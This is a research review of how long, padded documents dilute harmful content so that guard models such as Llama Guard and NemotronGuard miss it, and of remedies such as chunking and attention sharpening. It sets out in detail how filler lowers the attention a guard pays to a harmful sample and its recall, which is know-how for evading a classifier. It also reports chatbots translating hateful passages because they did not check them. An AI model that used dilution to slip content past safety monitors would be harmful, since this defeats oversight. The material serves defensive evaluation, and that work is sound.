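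Wikipedia is an unusual place to find a harmful request, so the researchers repeated the test with other filler, using six of the guard models. Between the shortest and longest documents, average recall fell from 69% to 27% when the filler was real chatbot conversations, from 84% to 49% when it was computer code, and from 72% to 39% when it was Chinese Wikipedia articles. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful documents, but the decline is far too large to be chance. A harmful request probably stands out more in code than in a conversation full of other requests.

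### From attention to verdict

To find out why filler has this effect, Chen and colleagues measured attention in the same six guard models (Llama Guard 3, both NemotronGuard versions, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard). They averaged the attention weights of the last input token, where each model computes its verdict, over the whole model. They then added up the weight separately for the harmful sample, the filler and the fixed instructions around the text.

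From the shortest to the longest documents, the weight on the harmful sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, and most of the lost weight went to the filler. The documents grew by a factor of 128, so the weight would have fallen much more if the models had weighted all tokens equally. The models still favored the sample, but not strongly enough to offset the added text.

The next measurement is the margin between the two possible verdicts:

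margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe".

These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a language model converts into probabilities. At a margin of 2, "unsafe" is about seven times as likely as "safe", and at a margin of −1, "safe" is nearly three times as likely as "unsafe". Adding filler shrank the average margin in all six models and left many harmful documents with margins below 0.

When copies of the sample replaced the filler, neither the attention nor the margin showed a general decline. The attention result is almost guaranteed, because a document made of copies has no filler to receive any of the attention. The stable margins are more informative, and they suggest that much of the 17.9-point loss in the repetition test came from the seven models outside this group, which include WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

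Attention, margin and recall could all fall with length without affecting one another. To check, Chen and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that a third quantity explains. For quantities x and y and document length z, measured on a logarithmic scale, the formula is

r(xy, without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

For example, if attention and margin had a correlation of 0.76 with each other, and correlations of −0.5 and −0.6 respectively with length, their partial correlation controlling for length would be 0.66.

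| Pair | Correlation | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The relationships remain fairly strong, but they are weaker evidence of a causal chain than they appear to be. A positive margin normally means an "unsafe" verdict, so margin and recall have to rise and fall together. The calculation uses 48 data points, one for each model at each length, and points from the same model are not independent. Three of the six models also share a base model. Once the effect of length is removed, much of the remaining variation is between models. A model that attends more to harmful samples may have higher recall for some other reason, such as better training data. Chen and colleagues write that the correlations do not establish strict causality.

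### Specialised attention heads

Attention in a language model is divided among hundreds of heads, each with its own set of weights. In the six guard models, 5% of the heads supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention to the harmful sample. Chen and colleagues measured how selective each head is with the ratio

σ = (attention to the sample / tokens in the sample) ÷ (attention to the filler / tokens in the filler).

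Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to a 100-token sample and 60% to 9,900 tokens of filler. Its σ, the ratio of attention per sample token to attention per filler token, is about 33. A head that gives both kinds of token equal attention has a σ of 1. The researchers ranked the heads by σ at every length, averaged each head's ranks and kept the top 5%. Most of these heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers.

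Fine-tuning on safety data seems to have strengthened these heads, not created them. Largely the same heads attended to the sample in each base model, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74. But fine-tuning concentrated the attention in the top heads. In the longest documents, Llama Guard 3's top heads accounted for 34% of the attention to the sample, compared with 20% for its base model's top heads.

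It is less clear that the heads respond to harm, because a head that picks out anything unusual would also get a high σ. Chen and colleagues calculated σ only for harmful samples, and a request about a crime inserted into a Wikipedia article also differs from the surrounding text in topic and style. Calculating σ for the harmless samples too would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Changing what the model attends to

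Two experiments changed the attention directly, in documents of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 words. In one, the researchers masked parts of the document.

| Text left visible | Harmful documents flagged |
|---|---|
| Whole document | 47.8% |
| Harmful sample only | 70.2% |
| Equal amount of filler only | 24.0% |

Removing the filler raised recall by more than 22 points. Keeping an equally short piece of filler instead of the harmful sample lowered recall, so the gain came from isolating the harmful sample and not just from shortening the text. This is strong evidence that filler causes many of the misses, although it does not show how.

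The last row is odd because the models flagged documents in which nothing harmful was visible. Some of these flags are probably ordinary false alarms, and the masking may have affected the models' verdicts. The 47.8% baseline is also higher than the main results suggest, since the same six models averaged about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. The masking experiment may have used a different subset of documents or a different way of reading the verdict, so the differences between its rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

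The other experiment left the whole document visible and strengthened the specialised heads. The researchers multiplied each head's attention to the harmful sample by a factor α, then rescaled the weights so that they again added up to 1. If a head gives the sample 10% of its attention, an α of 8 raises this to

(8 × 0.10) / (8 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 47%.

Recall rose by 1.5 points with an α of 2, by 3.8 with 4 and by 6.4 with 8. Scaling an equal number of random heads in the same way changed recall by no more than 0.3 points. Attention to the sample therefore influences the verdict, but the strongest setting recovered only about a quarter as much recall as masking the filler did. The comparison also favours the specialised heads, because most random heads give the sample so little attention that even multiplying it by eight adds little. A stricter control would add the same amount of attention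 in both groups.

Weaker attention in these heads is thus shown to be part of the mechanism, but how much it contributes is uncertain. Filler could also change the verdict by making the text itself look safer, as friendly words did in the earlier tests on toxicity classifiers. Chen and colleagues also used the analysis to develop remedies that need no retraining.

### Harmful passages inside harmless tasks

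A guard model only labels text, while a chatbot that receives the same document usually has another task, such as translating it. Chu and colleagues paired each of their 1,357 harmful passages with nine harmless tasks and gave every combination to nine language models. OpenAI's moderation service then classified each response as harmful or not. In this main test, the models received each passage without any surrounding text that could dilute it.

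| Model | Harmful responses, average over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 9% |
| Gemma | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% |
| Vicuna | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |

GPT-5.2 produced harmful responses more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Averaged over the models, 51% of translations and 40% of summaries were harmful, compared with 7% of new posts on the passage's topic. A faithful translation reproduces whatever is in the original, while a new post is harmful only if the model writes harmful text of its own.

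On average, a passage of graphic violence led to harmful responses in 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful passage. Chu and colleagues used only hateful passages in their later experiments, including the tests of safeguards, so those results may not hold for violence or for dangerous instructions.

### Failing to notice harm and continuing anyway

A model that produces a harmful translation may have recognised the passage as hateful and translated it because the user asked. To investigate, Chu and colleagues had six older models translate the 94 hateful passages under different instructions. When the prompt told the models to check the text for violations first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models' rates were below 5%. In more than 93% of cases, the models acted on their own assessments, refusing passages they had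 called harmful and translating those they had called harmless.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but do not always check for it. That is plausible, but an instruction to look for violations also hints that the user would welcome a refusal, and this hint alone might change the behaviour of a model that had already recognised the hate. Asking for a label in one chat and a translation in another would show more clearly which passages the model recognises as hateful but still translates.

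The developer may also intend the model to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how its models should behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model should not produce hazardous information by itself but may transform it when the user supplies it. The model may not transform sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplies it. Such rules permit a model to translate a user's dangerous document, so the translation is little evidence of whether the model detected the harm. Chu and colleagues prefer a stricter standard and cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public. But moderators, journalists and investigators need translations of hateful texts.

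### Share and length in translation

Some of Chu and colleagues' smaller experiments resemble the SafetyNIAH design but use refusals instead of labels. The researchers shortened the hateful passages to about 100 tokens each, and people judged the resulting translations.

The researchers built texts of about 1,000 tokens from ten pieces and made between one and all ten pieces harmful, to vary the harmful share at a fixed length. As that share rose from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful translations fell by 49 percentage points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3. These four models refused more often when more of the text was hateful. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never refused at any share, and Vicuna's results varied mainly because its output was unstable.

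To vary the length at a fixed share, they repeated one harmful piece until it took up as much as half of the model's context limit. This made little difference to four of the models. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate of harmful translations rose near the maximum length, by up to 8 and 21 points respectively. As in SafetyNIAH, share generally mattered more than length, and very long inputs caused some extra failures.

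Tests that repeat one harmful passage probably understate how easy it is to recognise a text that is harmful throughout. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations was 30 percentage points lower with five different hateful pieces than with five copies of one. Different pieces give a model more independent chances to recognise the hate than copies do. SafetyNIAH also uses copies, so its results may have the same weakness.

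When one of the five pieces in a text was hateful, the cautious models mostly did worst if that piece was in the middle. Llama 3 produced a harmful translation 80% of the time when the hateful piece came third. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced fewer harmful translations from the middle, but only because they tended to skip that part. A lower rate of harmful output can therefore come from poor translation as well as better detection.

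### Checking the document in chunks

The external safeguards in the study only label the input, so they do not have to choose between flagging a harmful passage and continuing with the task. As described earlier, all three versions of Llama Guard missed most of the hateful passages when three news texts surrounded them. Chu and colleagues then split the combined text into chunks of at most 300 words and ran each safeguard on every chunk separately. The table shows how often Qwen3 then produced a harmful translation.

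| Safeguard | Whole text | 300-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 5.3% | 1.1% |

With models more cautious than Qwen3, a harmful translation required the safeguard to miss the passage and the model to translate it. Gemma, for example, produced harmful translations in only 9.6% of cases when Llama Guard 3 checked the whole text, because Gemma refused or failed to translate most of the rest. These lower rates are therefore only a minimum for how often the safeguard missed the passage.

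Splitting the text into chunks helped because a harmful passage makes up a larger share of a chunk than of the whole document. The hateful passages average 276 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so one can fill two thirds of a 300-word chunk. The newer versions of Llama Guard benefited most, and Llama Guard 3 missed far fewer passages in the split text than its predecessors did.

Chunking improved detection, but the original Llama Guard still missed more than the 5.3% of passages it had missed when it checked them alone. A fixed boundary can cut a passage in two, and each part then shares its chunk with news text. Chunking may also cause more false alarms, since each additional chunk is another chance for one. This experiment could not measure that effect because all 94 documents contained a hateful passage.

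## Benchmarks and the comparison of insertion sizes

Most test sets lack something needed to compare insertion sizes because they were designed to answer other questions. The chunking experiment had a similar limitation, since it could not measure false alarms.

Some recent test sets are broad but don't record the size of the harmful part. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) presents ModerationBench, which contains 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) merges existing datasets into one collection with 106 categories of content. FineHarm, the dataset in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), does label every token in 29,000 pairs of prompts and chatbot responses, but the labels come from a heuristic rather than from people.

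| Test set | Smallest labelled unit | Length of text | Controls harmful share | Controls position | Measures false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertions by Zhang and colleagues | Inserted word | One prompt | No | Yes | Partly, with neutral words |
| HateCheck | Whole text | 9 words on average | No | No | Yes |
| XSTest | Whole prompt | One sentence | No | No | Yes |
| TaeBench | Whole text | Comments and tweets | No | No | Only in an extended version |
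| Toxic Spans | Character | About 35 words on average | No | No | Only inside toxic comments |
| Sentence lists by Ghorbanpour and Fraser | Sentence | 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SafetyNIAH | Inserted sample | 256 to 32,768 words | Partly, through text length | Yes | Yes |
| FineHarm | Token | Chatbot responses | No | No | Yes |
| ModerationBench | Whole post | Social media posts | No | No | Yes |
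| GuardEval | Whole text | Mixed | No | No | Within an overall score |

Only the sentence lists and SafetyNIAH control the harmful share, and neither compares insertion sizes. Every insertion in the lists is one sentence. The samples that Chen and colleagues insert vary in length, but they come from many benchmarks, some with much longer samples than others. A comparison of short and long samples would therefore also be a comparison of benchmarks that differ in their kinds of harm and labelling rules.

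The most tightly controlled texts are very short. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, made each harmless case by changing as little as possible in a hateful one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, turned safe prompts into unsafe ones with minimal edits. Both sets can show that changing a single word changes the verdict. But one word is 11% of an average HateCheck case, so the results are weak evidence of how the same word would affect the verdict on a page of text.

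Toxic Spans seems better suited to the question, since its highlighted spans range from one word to 176. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives an average of 2.29 words per span, or roughly 7% of an average comment. However, Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that single words such as "stupid" occur hundreds of times in the training data and are also common in the test data, while phrases are rarer and differ between the two. A program may therefore miss a phrase because the phrase was not in its training data, rather than because of its length.

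The choice of harmless texts also affects the measured false-alarm rate. ModerationBench includes 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and none of the four models in the main comparison by Majumdar and colleagues flagged any of them. On 1,000 random posts, the same models' published precision and recall imply that they flagged about 1.5% to 3.6% of the harmless ones. The organisations' posts are apparently too easy to classify to reveal ordinary false alarms.

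GuardEval's main result is a single macro-F1 score for each system. On prompts, Machlovi and colleagues report 0.83 for their own moderation model, 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.61 for Llama Guard. Their model had an advantage because it was trained on the same merged collection. One score over texts from many sources cannot show whether a system handles words better than passages.

### Differences that come with size

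A researcher who takes words, phrases, sentences and passages from existing datasets changes several things at once. The harmful share rises with size unless the host text grows too, and a sentence supplies context that a word lacks. Larger insertions also tend to contain more openly harmful words. If one in every 20 words of harmful text is openly offensive, and these words fall at random, the chance that an insertion of k words contains at least one is

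1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If each inserted word independently has a 5% chance of being on a list of offensive words, the chance that an insertion contains at least one listed word is 5% for a single word, 14% for a three-word phrase, 46% for a 12-word sentence and 98% for an 80-word passage. The list would therefore seem to detect passages far better than sentences, even though it checks only one word at a time.

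The bias can also go in the opposite direction. For their refusal experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose single words from a list of harm words, so every word was explicit, whereas harmful sentences are not always explicit.

The choice of word makes a large difference even when only one word is inserted. Zhang and colleagues took 40 words from across their ranking and added them one at a time to prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Words from the bottom percentile lowered refusal by 17 points on average, and words from the top percentile raised it by 37. In a test with only a few different insertions at each size, an effect of vocabulary could therefore easily look like an effect of size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should control vocabulary.

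Larger insertions also usually have clearer labels. About one in nine of the unfiltered texts that Zhu and colleagues collected for TaeBench would have been mislabeled if they had all kept their original labels. Such errors are probably more common with small insertions, because changing the only harmful word in a text can remove the harm, while changing one word of a harmful passage rarely does.

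### One score for several kinds of harm

Size also affects which kinds of harm a text can contain, since a single word can rarely give usable instructions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin's study of moderation criteria shows how badly this could distort a comparison of sizes. They scored the models on separate labels for offensive wording, harmful intent and actionable detail, and also on each dataset's original labels, which merge several kinds of harm. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on public comments.

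| Label | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm, original labels | 77% | 92% |
| Offensive wording | 57% | 91% |
| Harmful intent | 92% | 25% |
| Actionable detail | 99% | 50% |

The model missed three quarters of the comments with harmful intent, which can't be inferred from its 92% recall on the original labels. These misses also barely lowered its accuracy, because few comments expressed harmful intent and a verdict of "safe" was nearly always right. The 50% for actionable detail is probably based on only a few comments, since all four models in the study scored either 50% or 75%.

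If a test used single words labelled for offensive wording and sentences labelled for harmful intent, recall at these rates would fall from 91% to 25%. The change of criterion would cause the drop, but the experimenter might attribute it to the size of the insertions.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin also tested whether the models change their verdicts when the criterion changes. For each pair of criteria, they took the texts whose correct labels differ and counted how often a model got both labels right. One text, a question about how to get away with killing someone, shows harmful intent but contains no usable method. Llama 3.1 labelled it unsafe under both criteria.

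In a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the four models got both labels right for only 6% to 17% of the texts whose correct labels for intent and actionable detail differed. Their accuracy on the dataset's original labels was 90% to 94%. Most of the models' errors on intent in the public comments were missed harmful cases, but three of the four models produced more false alarms than misses when judging the conversations for intent or actionable detail.

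The labels derived from GPT-4.1's scores agreed fairly well with the judgments of five people who checked 200 texts. The majority verdict matched the derived label for 82% of the texts on wording, 84% on intent and 98% on actionable detail. The sample was chosen to include many texts whose labels differ between criteria, so it was probably harder to label than average.

### Trigger words and near-copies

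Test sets can also make harm too easy to recognise. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, using word clouds of the most frequent words and two- and three-word phrases. Openly negative words such as "steal" were unusually prominent, as were phrases that make bad intent explicit, such as "without getting caught".

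Golchin and Wetter argue that people with harmful aims rarely write as openly as the requests in these test sets. The word clouds are good evidence that the test sets repeat the same wording, but they include no real requests for comparison. The repetition is still a problem for research on size, because a short request from these sets may be easy to detect due to a familiar trigger, which would not apply to a short request worded differently. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, deleting hedging phrases such as "without getting caught" lowered refusal.

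More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests counted as near-identical to another in the collection at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the looser threshold, compared with 3.5% for the maths problems.

Near-copies make a test set smaller than it looks. Suppose 400 requests form 100 groups of four, and the verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.8. The set then gives about as much information as

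400 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 118

separate requests.

### Judges whose errors vary

Many experiments rely on a safety judge to label texts or count harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether judges' accuracy changes with the attack, the chatbot that wrote the response and the kind of harm. The responses came from four chatbots, which received 100 HarmBench requests either directly or through one of four attacks. People rated only 22% of the responses harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

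The researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On responses to direct requests, HarmBench's own judge was 45% accurate when the chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate when it was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A different threshold would not have fixed the low accuracy. For the Llama chatbot, the AUROC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

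Using several judges did not help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges had judged most accurately, average accuracy rose to 70%, and even that figure is inflated by the selection.

Errors of this kind can hide an effect of insertion size. If a judge flags a fraction t of the harmful texts and a fraction u of the harmless ones, and a fraction p of all the texts is really harmful, the judge reports a rate of

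tp + u(1 − p).

A judge that flags 60% of harmful responses and 50% of harmless ones (t = 0.6, u = 0.5) is only slightly better than chance. If 60% of chatbot responses are harmful after a passage and 40% after a single word, this judge flags 56% and 54% of them, which shrinks the difference from 20 percentage points to 2.

A judge's errors can also create a difference between insertion sizes. Suppose half the responses are harmful at both sizes, and the judge flags 80% of the harmful ones. If it also flags 20% of the harmless responses for words and 40% for passages, the reported rates are 50% and 60%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not vary insertion size, and judges probably do better on ordinary texts than on responses that another judge had already misjudged or flagged as harmful. But if error rates depend on the attack and the chatbot, they could also depend on size.

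### An experiment that would isolate size

A better experiment would express the same harmful meaning at every insertion size, with an explicit and an implicit version at each size. The table shows these versions for an insult to the gardening club's tulip growers.

| Size | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Word | our **idiotic** tulip growers | our **"gifted"** tulip growers |
| Phrase | our tulip growers, **those utter idiots** | our tulip growers, **bless their hearts** |
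| Sentence | **Our tulip growers are idiots who could not plant a bulb unaided** | **Our tulip growers may one day learn which way up bulbs go** |
| Passage | 80 words that repeat the insult openly | 80 words of mock praise |

The passage has to elaborate on the insult without adding a threat or a second target. It will still add some meaning, so it can only approximately match the insult. In a similar test for dangerous instructions, the smallest insertion would have to be a sentence.

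Every version also needs a harmless counterpart of the same length in the same place, such as "our tireless tulip growers". Some counterparts should use alarming words innocently, as in "our idiot-proof tulips". Bland text alone would make false alarms look too rare, as the organisations' posts do in ModerationBench.

At a given harmful share, the total number of words is the size of the insertion divided by the share.

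| Insertion | 5% share | 1% share | 0.25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word (1) | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Phrase (3) | 60 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Sentence (12) | 240 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Passage (80) | 1,600 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

Each column compares insertion sizes at one share, but the texts get longer from top to bottom. If two texts both have 1,200 words, one with the phrase and one with the sentence, their shares differ by a factor of four. Size, share and length cannot all vary independently when each text has one insertion. Repeating the insertion partly solves this problem. Four phrases in a text of 1,200 words make up the same share as one sentence, but they also give the classifier four chances to detect harmful text.

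Ghorbanpour and Fraser built their prompts from random sentences because they considered this much control impossible with coherent documents. An experimenter could come close to it by writing one long document for each meaning and cutting it to the required lengths. With three positions, the design has 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 conditions, so each meaning yields 72 harmful texts and 72 harmless ones. The classifier's threshold must stay the same throughout, and the results should include recall and the false alarm rate for every size.

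People would have to label every version in its host text, and HateCheck provides a useful model. Five annotators judged each case, and Röttger and colleagues removed any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also removed all other cases from the same template to keep the groups in the test balanced. In the size experiment, removing every version of a meaning whenever one version is doubtful would keep the same meanings at every size. However, meanings too ambiguous to express in one word would drop out, so the results would apply only to fairly clear harm.

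### How many items the comparison needs

Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 passages and 70 of 100 single words, and the two groups express different meanings. At the 95% level, the margin of error for the difference between two separate groups of n items is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. For 100 items per group, the margin is 11.9 points. The true difference could lie anywhere between about −2 and 22 points, so the result is within sampling error. With 400 items per group, the margin falls to 6.0 points and the range is 4 to 16, which clearly excludes zero. An observed gap of 10 points between these rates first becomes significant at 143 items per group.

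An experimenter should plan for more than 143 items per group, because the observed gap will often be smaller than the true one. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, an experiment with 100 items per group has about a 38% chance of finding a significant difference. With 400 items per group, the chance is about 91%.

Recall is measured only on the harmful items. ModerationBench has 1,000 random posts, but people judged only 27 of them (2.7%) unsafe. Gemini 3.5's recall of 67% on those 27 posts therefore has a margin of error of about 18 points.

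Writing each meaning at both sizes reduces the number of items needed. Some meanings are easy or hard to detect at any size, and comparing the two versions of each meaning removes this variation. Here are invented results for 100 meanings, each written as a word and as a passage.

| | Word caught | Word missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage caught | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Passage missed | 2 | 18 | 20 |
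| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The recall rates are still 80% and 70%, but only the 14 meanings with different verdicts affect the comparison. If b meanings are caught only as passages and c only as words, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

With b = 12 and c = 2, this gives a margin of 7.1 points, so the true difference probably lies between 3 and 17 points. With 100 meanings, the difference is now significant, although the same recall rates were inconclusive for separate items. Pairing helps only if the verdicts on the two versions tend to agree. If the verdicts were unrelated, b would be about 24 and c about 14, and the margin would return to 11.9 points.

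The refusal experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the benefit of comparing each prompt with and without the added word. With just 55 prompts, the 95% interval for the increase in refusal rate when the word was added at the start was 22 to 40 percentage points.

Four insertion sizes can be paired in six ways. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference could be as high as 30%. The experimenter should choose the main comparison in advance or apply a stricter test to all six, as Zhang and colleagues did when they repeated their tests on seven more models.

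## Choosing how much text a classifier inspects at once

An experiment on insertion size would also need to hold constant the inspection unit, which is the amount of text a classifier judges at one time. The unit can be a token, a sentence, a chunk of a few hundred words or the whole text. The test with 300-word chunks showed that splitting text into chunks reduces dilution. For example, an 80-word insult makes up 31% of a 256-word chunk but only 0.25% of a 32,000-word document.

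Smaller units of text give a classifier less context, which it may need to distinguish a threat from a quotation of one. They also require more classifications, so there are more chances for a false alarm.

### False alarms across many chunks

A document of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, that its errors are independent, and that one flagged chunk is enough to flag the document. The chance of a false alarm on a harmless document is then

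1 − 0.99¹²⁸ = 72%.

To bring this down to 1%, the rate per chunk would have to fall to about 1 in 12,700. A threshold that strict would let many harmful chunks through.

Chen and colleagues measured this rate for six guard models using 256-word chunks. On average, the models wrongly flagged 45% of harmless documents at this length, compared with 14% of harmless documents that fit in a single chunk. The increase is smaller than independent errors at 14% per chunk would produce because only one or two chunks contain a harmless sample from a safety benchmark, which may look suspicious. The rest contain Wikipedia text that several guard models had already classified as safe. If errors were independent, the two measured rates would imply that the models flagged about 0.36% of the Wikipedia chunks. Ordinary, unscreened documents would probably cause more false alarms.

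The next table shows the effect of chunk size in the longest documents. Except in the first row, the recall figures are estimates from the published F1 scores and false alarm rates.

| Chunk size | Chunks | Unsafe recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1 | 29% | 16% | 0.40 |
| 512 words | 64 | 79% | 35% | 0.78 |
| 256 words | 128 | 85% | 45% | 0.78 |
| 128 words | 256 | 90% | 58% | 0.77 |
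| 64 words | 512 | 95% | 75% | 0.76 |

F1 hardly changes when chunks shrink from 512 words to 64, although the false alarm rate more than doubles. The extra false alarms have a limited effect on F1 here because 58% of the test documents are harmful. If only 100 of 10,000 documents were harmful, 512-word chunks would find about 79 of them and raise about 3,500 false alarms. Chunks of 64 words would find 16 more harmful documents and raise about 4,000 more false alarms.

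### Harm that no single chunk contains

If a harmful passage of k words falls at a random place in a document with chunks of W words, the chance that a boundary splits it is

(k − 1) / W, for k up to W.

When a document is divided into consecutive 256-word chunks, a chunk boundary has a 0.8% chance of splitting a three-word phrase inserted at a random position, a 4% chance of splitting a 12-word sentence and a 31% chance of splitting an 80-word passage. With 64-word chunks, the chance is 17% for the sentence, and the passage is always split because it is longer than a chunk.

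A classifier can still catch harmful text that is split between two chunks. For example, half of an 80-word rant about tulip growers is still recognizable as a rant. Dangerous instructions are more likely to be missed when split, because the list of materials may land in one chunk and the steps in the next, and neither part may look alarming alone.

Overlapping chunks can keep a short passage whole, but they also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each 256-word chunk repeats the last 79 words of the one before, every 80-word passage appears whole in at least one chunk. The document then needs 185 chunks instead of 128. If each chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the document rises from 72% to about 84%. The true increase would be smaller, because overlapping chunks share words, so they tend to share errors.

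Overlapping chunks do not help when the harm depends on two distant parts of a document. Suppose the gardening club's annual report mentions on page 2 that some members call the newcomers "dandelions", and recommends on page 40 that the club "pull up every dandelion before spring". Read separately, the first remark is mildly unkind and the second is gardening advice. Only a reader who connects them would see a threat to drive the newcomers out. A system that flags a document when any one chunk looks harmful would miss this threat, even if it classified every chunk correctly.

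The SafetyNIAH documents cannot reveal this weakness, because each harmful sample sits in one place. Chen and colleagues also tested prompts that contain many examples of a chatbot answering harmful requests. The harm is spread throughout these prompts, but each example is harmful by itself, so chunking suits them unusually well. With chunking, all six guards caught every prompt.

### Three remedies without retraining

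Chen and colleagues used their analysis of attention to develop two methods that need no retraining, and a third that chooses settings for the other two. Their chunked detection splits a text into non-overlapping chunks of a fixed number of words. The guard judges each chunk separately, and one "unsafe" verdict makes the whole text unsafe. Chunks of 128 words gave the highest F1 for documents of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and chunks of 256 words did best at 32,768. The differences were mostly under two points. Some of them may mean little, because treating a 256-word document as a single 256-word chunk lowered F1 by one point, although it should have changed nothing.

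Attention-head sharpening leaves the text whole and changes the guard. It acts on the few attention heads that favour harmful samples over filler. As in attention pooling, each head weights a token j in proportion to exp(m_j). Sharpening replaces this with

exp(m_j / τ), with τ below 1.

If a head gives each token of the harmful sample 5 times the weight of a filler token, setting τ to 0.5 squares that ratio to 25. A 100-token sample in 9,900 tokens of filler then gets 20% of that head's attention instead of 5%. Multiplying attention to the sample, as in the earlier experiment, required knowing where the sample was. Sharpening does not, because it amplifies whatever differences in weight the head already produces. If a head gives more weight to unusual text of any kind, sharpening will amplify that too.

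The third method, routing by length, works as follows:

1. The guard judges the whole text. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system flags the text and stops.
2. Otherwise, the system looks up the text's length, and whether it is a prompt or a response, in a table with 16 cells.
3. It applies the setting in that cell, which may be a chunk size, a sharpening setting or no further check.

The researchers filled in a separate table for each guard and method by trying every setting on 70% of the SafetyNIAH samples and keeping the one with the highest F1.

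They then tested both methods on the remaining SafetyNIAH samples, two collections of long attacks, and two collections of chatbot responses padded with Wikipedia text. Routed chunking raised the average score across these five tests by 21.8 points, and routed sharpening raised it by 12.6.

| Guard model | Average score before | Gain from chunking | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V2 | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
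| NemotronGuard V3 | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |

Chunking barely helped the two guards that already did well. It did not change either of Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores on padded responses, presumably because the table listed no further check for it. PolyGuard gained two points on SafetyNIAH and lost two on one set of responses.

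The averages probably overstate how well both methods work. The two attack collections contain no harmless texts, so the researchers measured only recall on them, which does not penalise false alarms. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain from chunking comes from one of these collections, where its recall rose from 11% to 100%. Its recall had been low there because the examples in the prompt led it to give unreadable output in 88% of cases, which is a different problem from dilution.

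On SafetyNIAH, chunking raised the average false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. In the padded responses, the rate sometimes fell, probably again because of unreadable output. The routing system treats a first "unsafe" verdict as final, but it continues after unreadable output, which counts as a false alarm on harmless texts. A second attempt can therefore correct that kind of false alarm.

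A single fixed chunking setting for all lengths achieved 20.4 of the 21.8 points, so a developer could skip the routing table and lose little accuracy.

Chunking with routing processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single call for texts of 256 words, and 2.9 times as many for texts of 32,768 words. For sharpening, the figure rose from 1.5 to 1.8 times. Sharpening requires access to the guard's attention layers, so unlike chunking, it can't be used with a closed service. On the longest documents, the best sharpening setting reached an F1 of only 0.56, compared with 0.78 for chunking.

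### Scoring every token of a reply

A chatbot's reply appears on the screen a few words at a time, so a guard that waits for the whole reply either lets the user read harmful text first or delays the reply. Streaming guards classify the text while the chatbot is still generating it. Many of them classify every token using the prompt and the whole reply so far, so they keep the earlier context that chunking discards and lack only the text that comes later.

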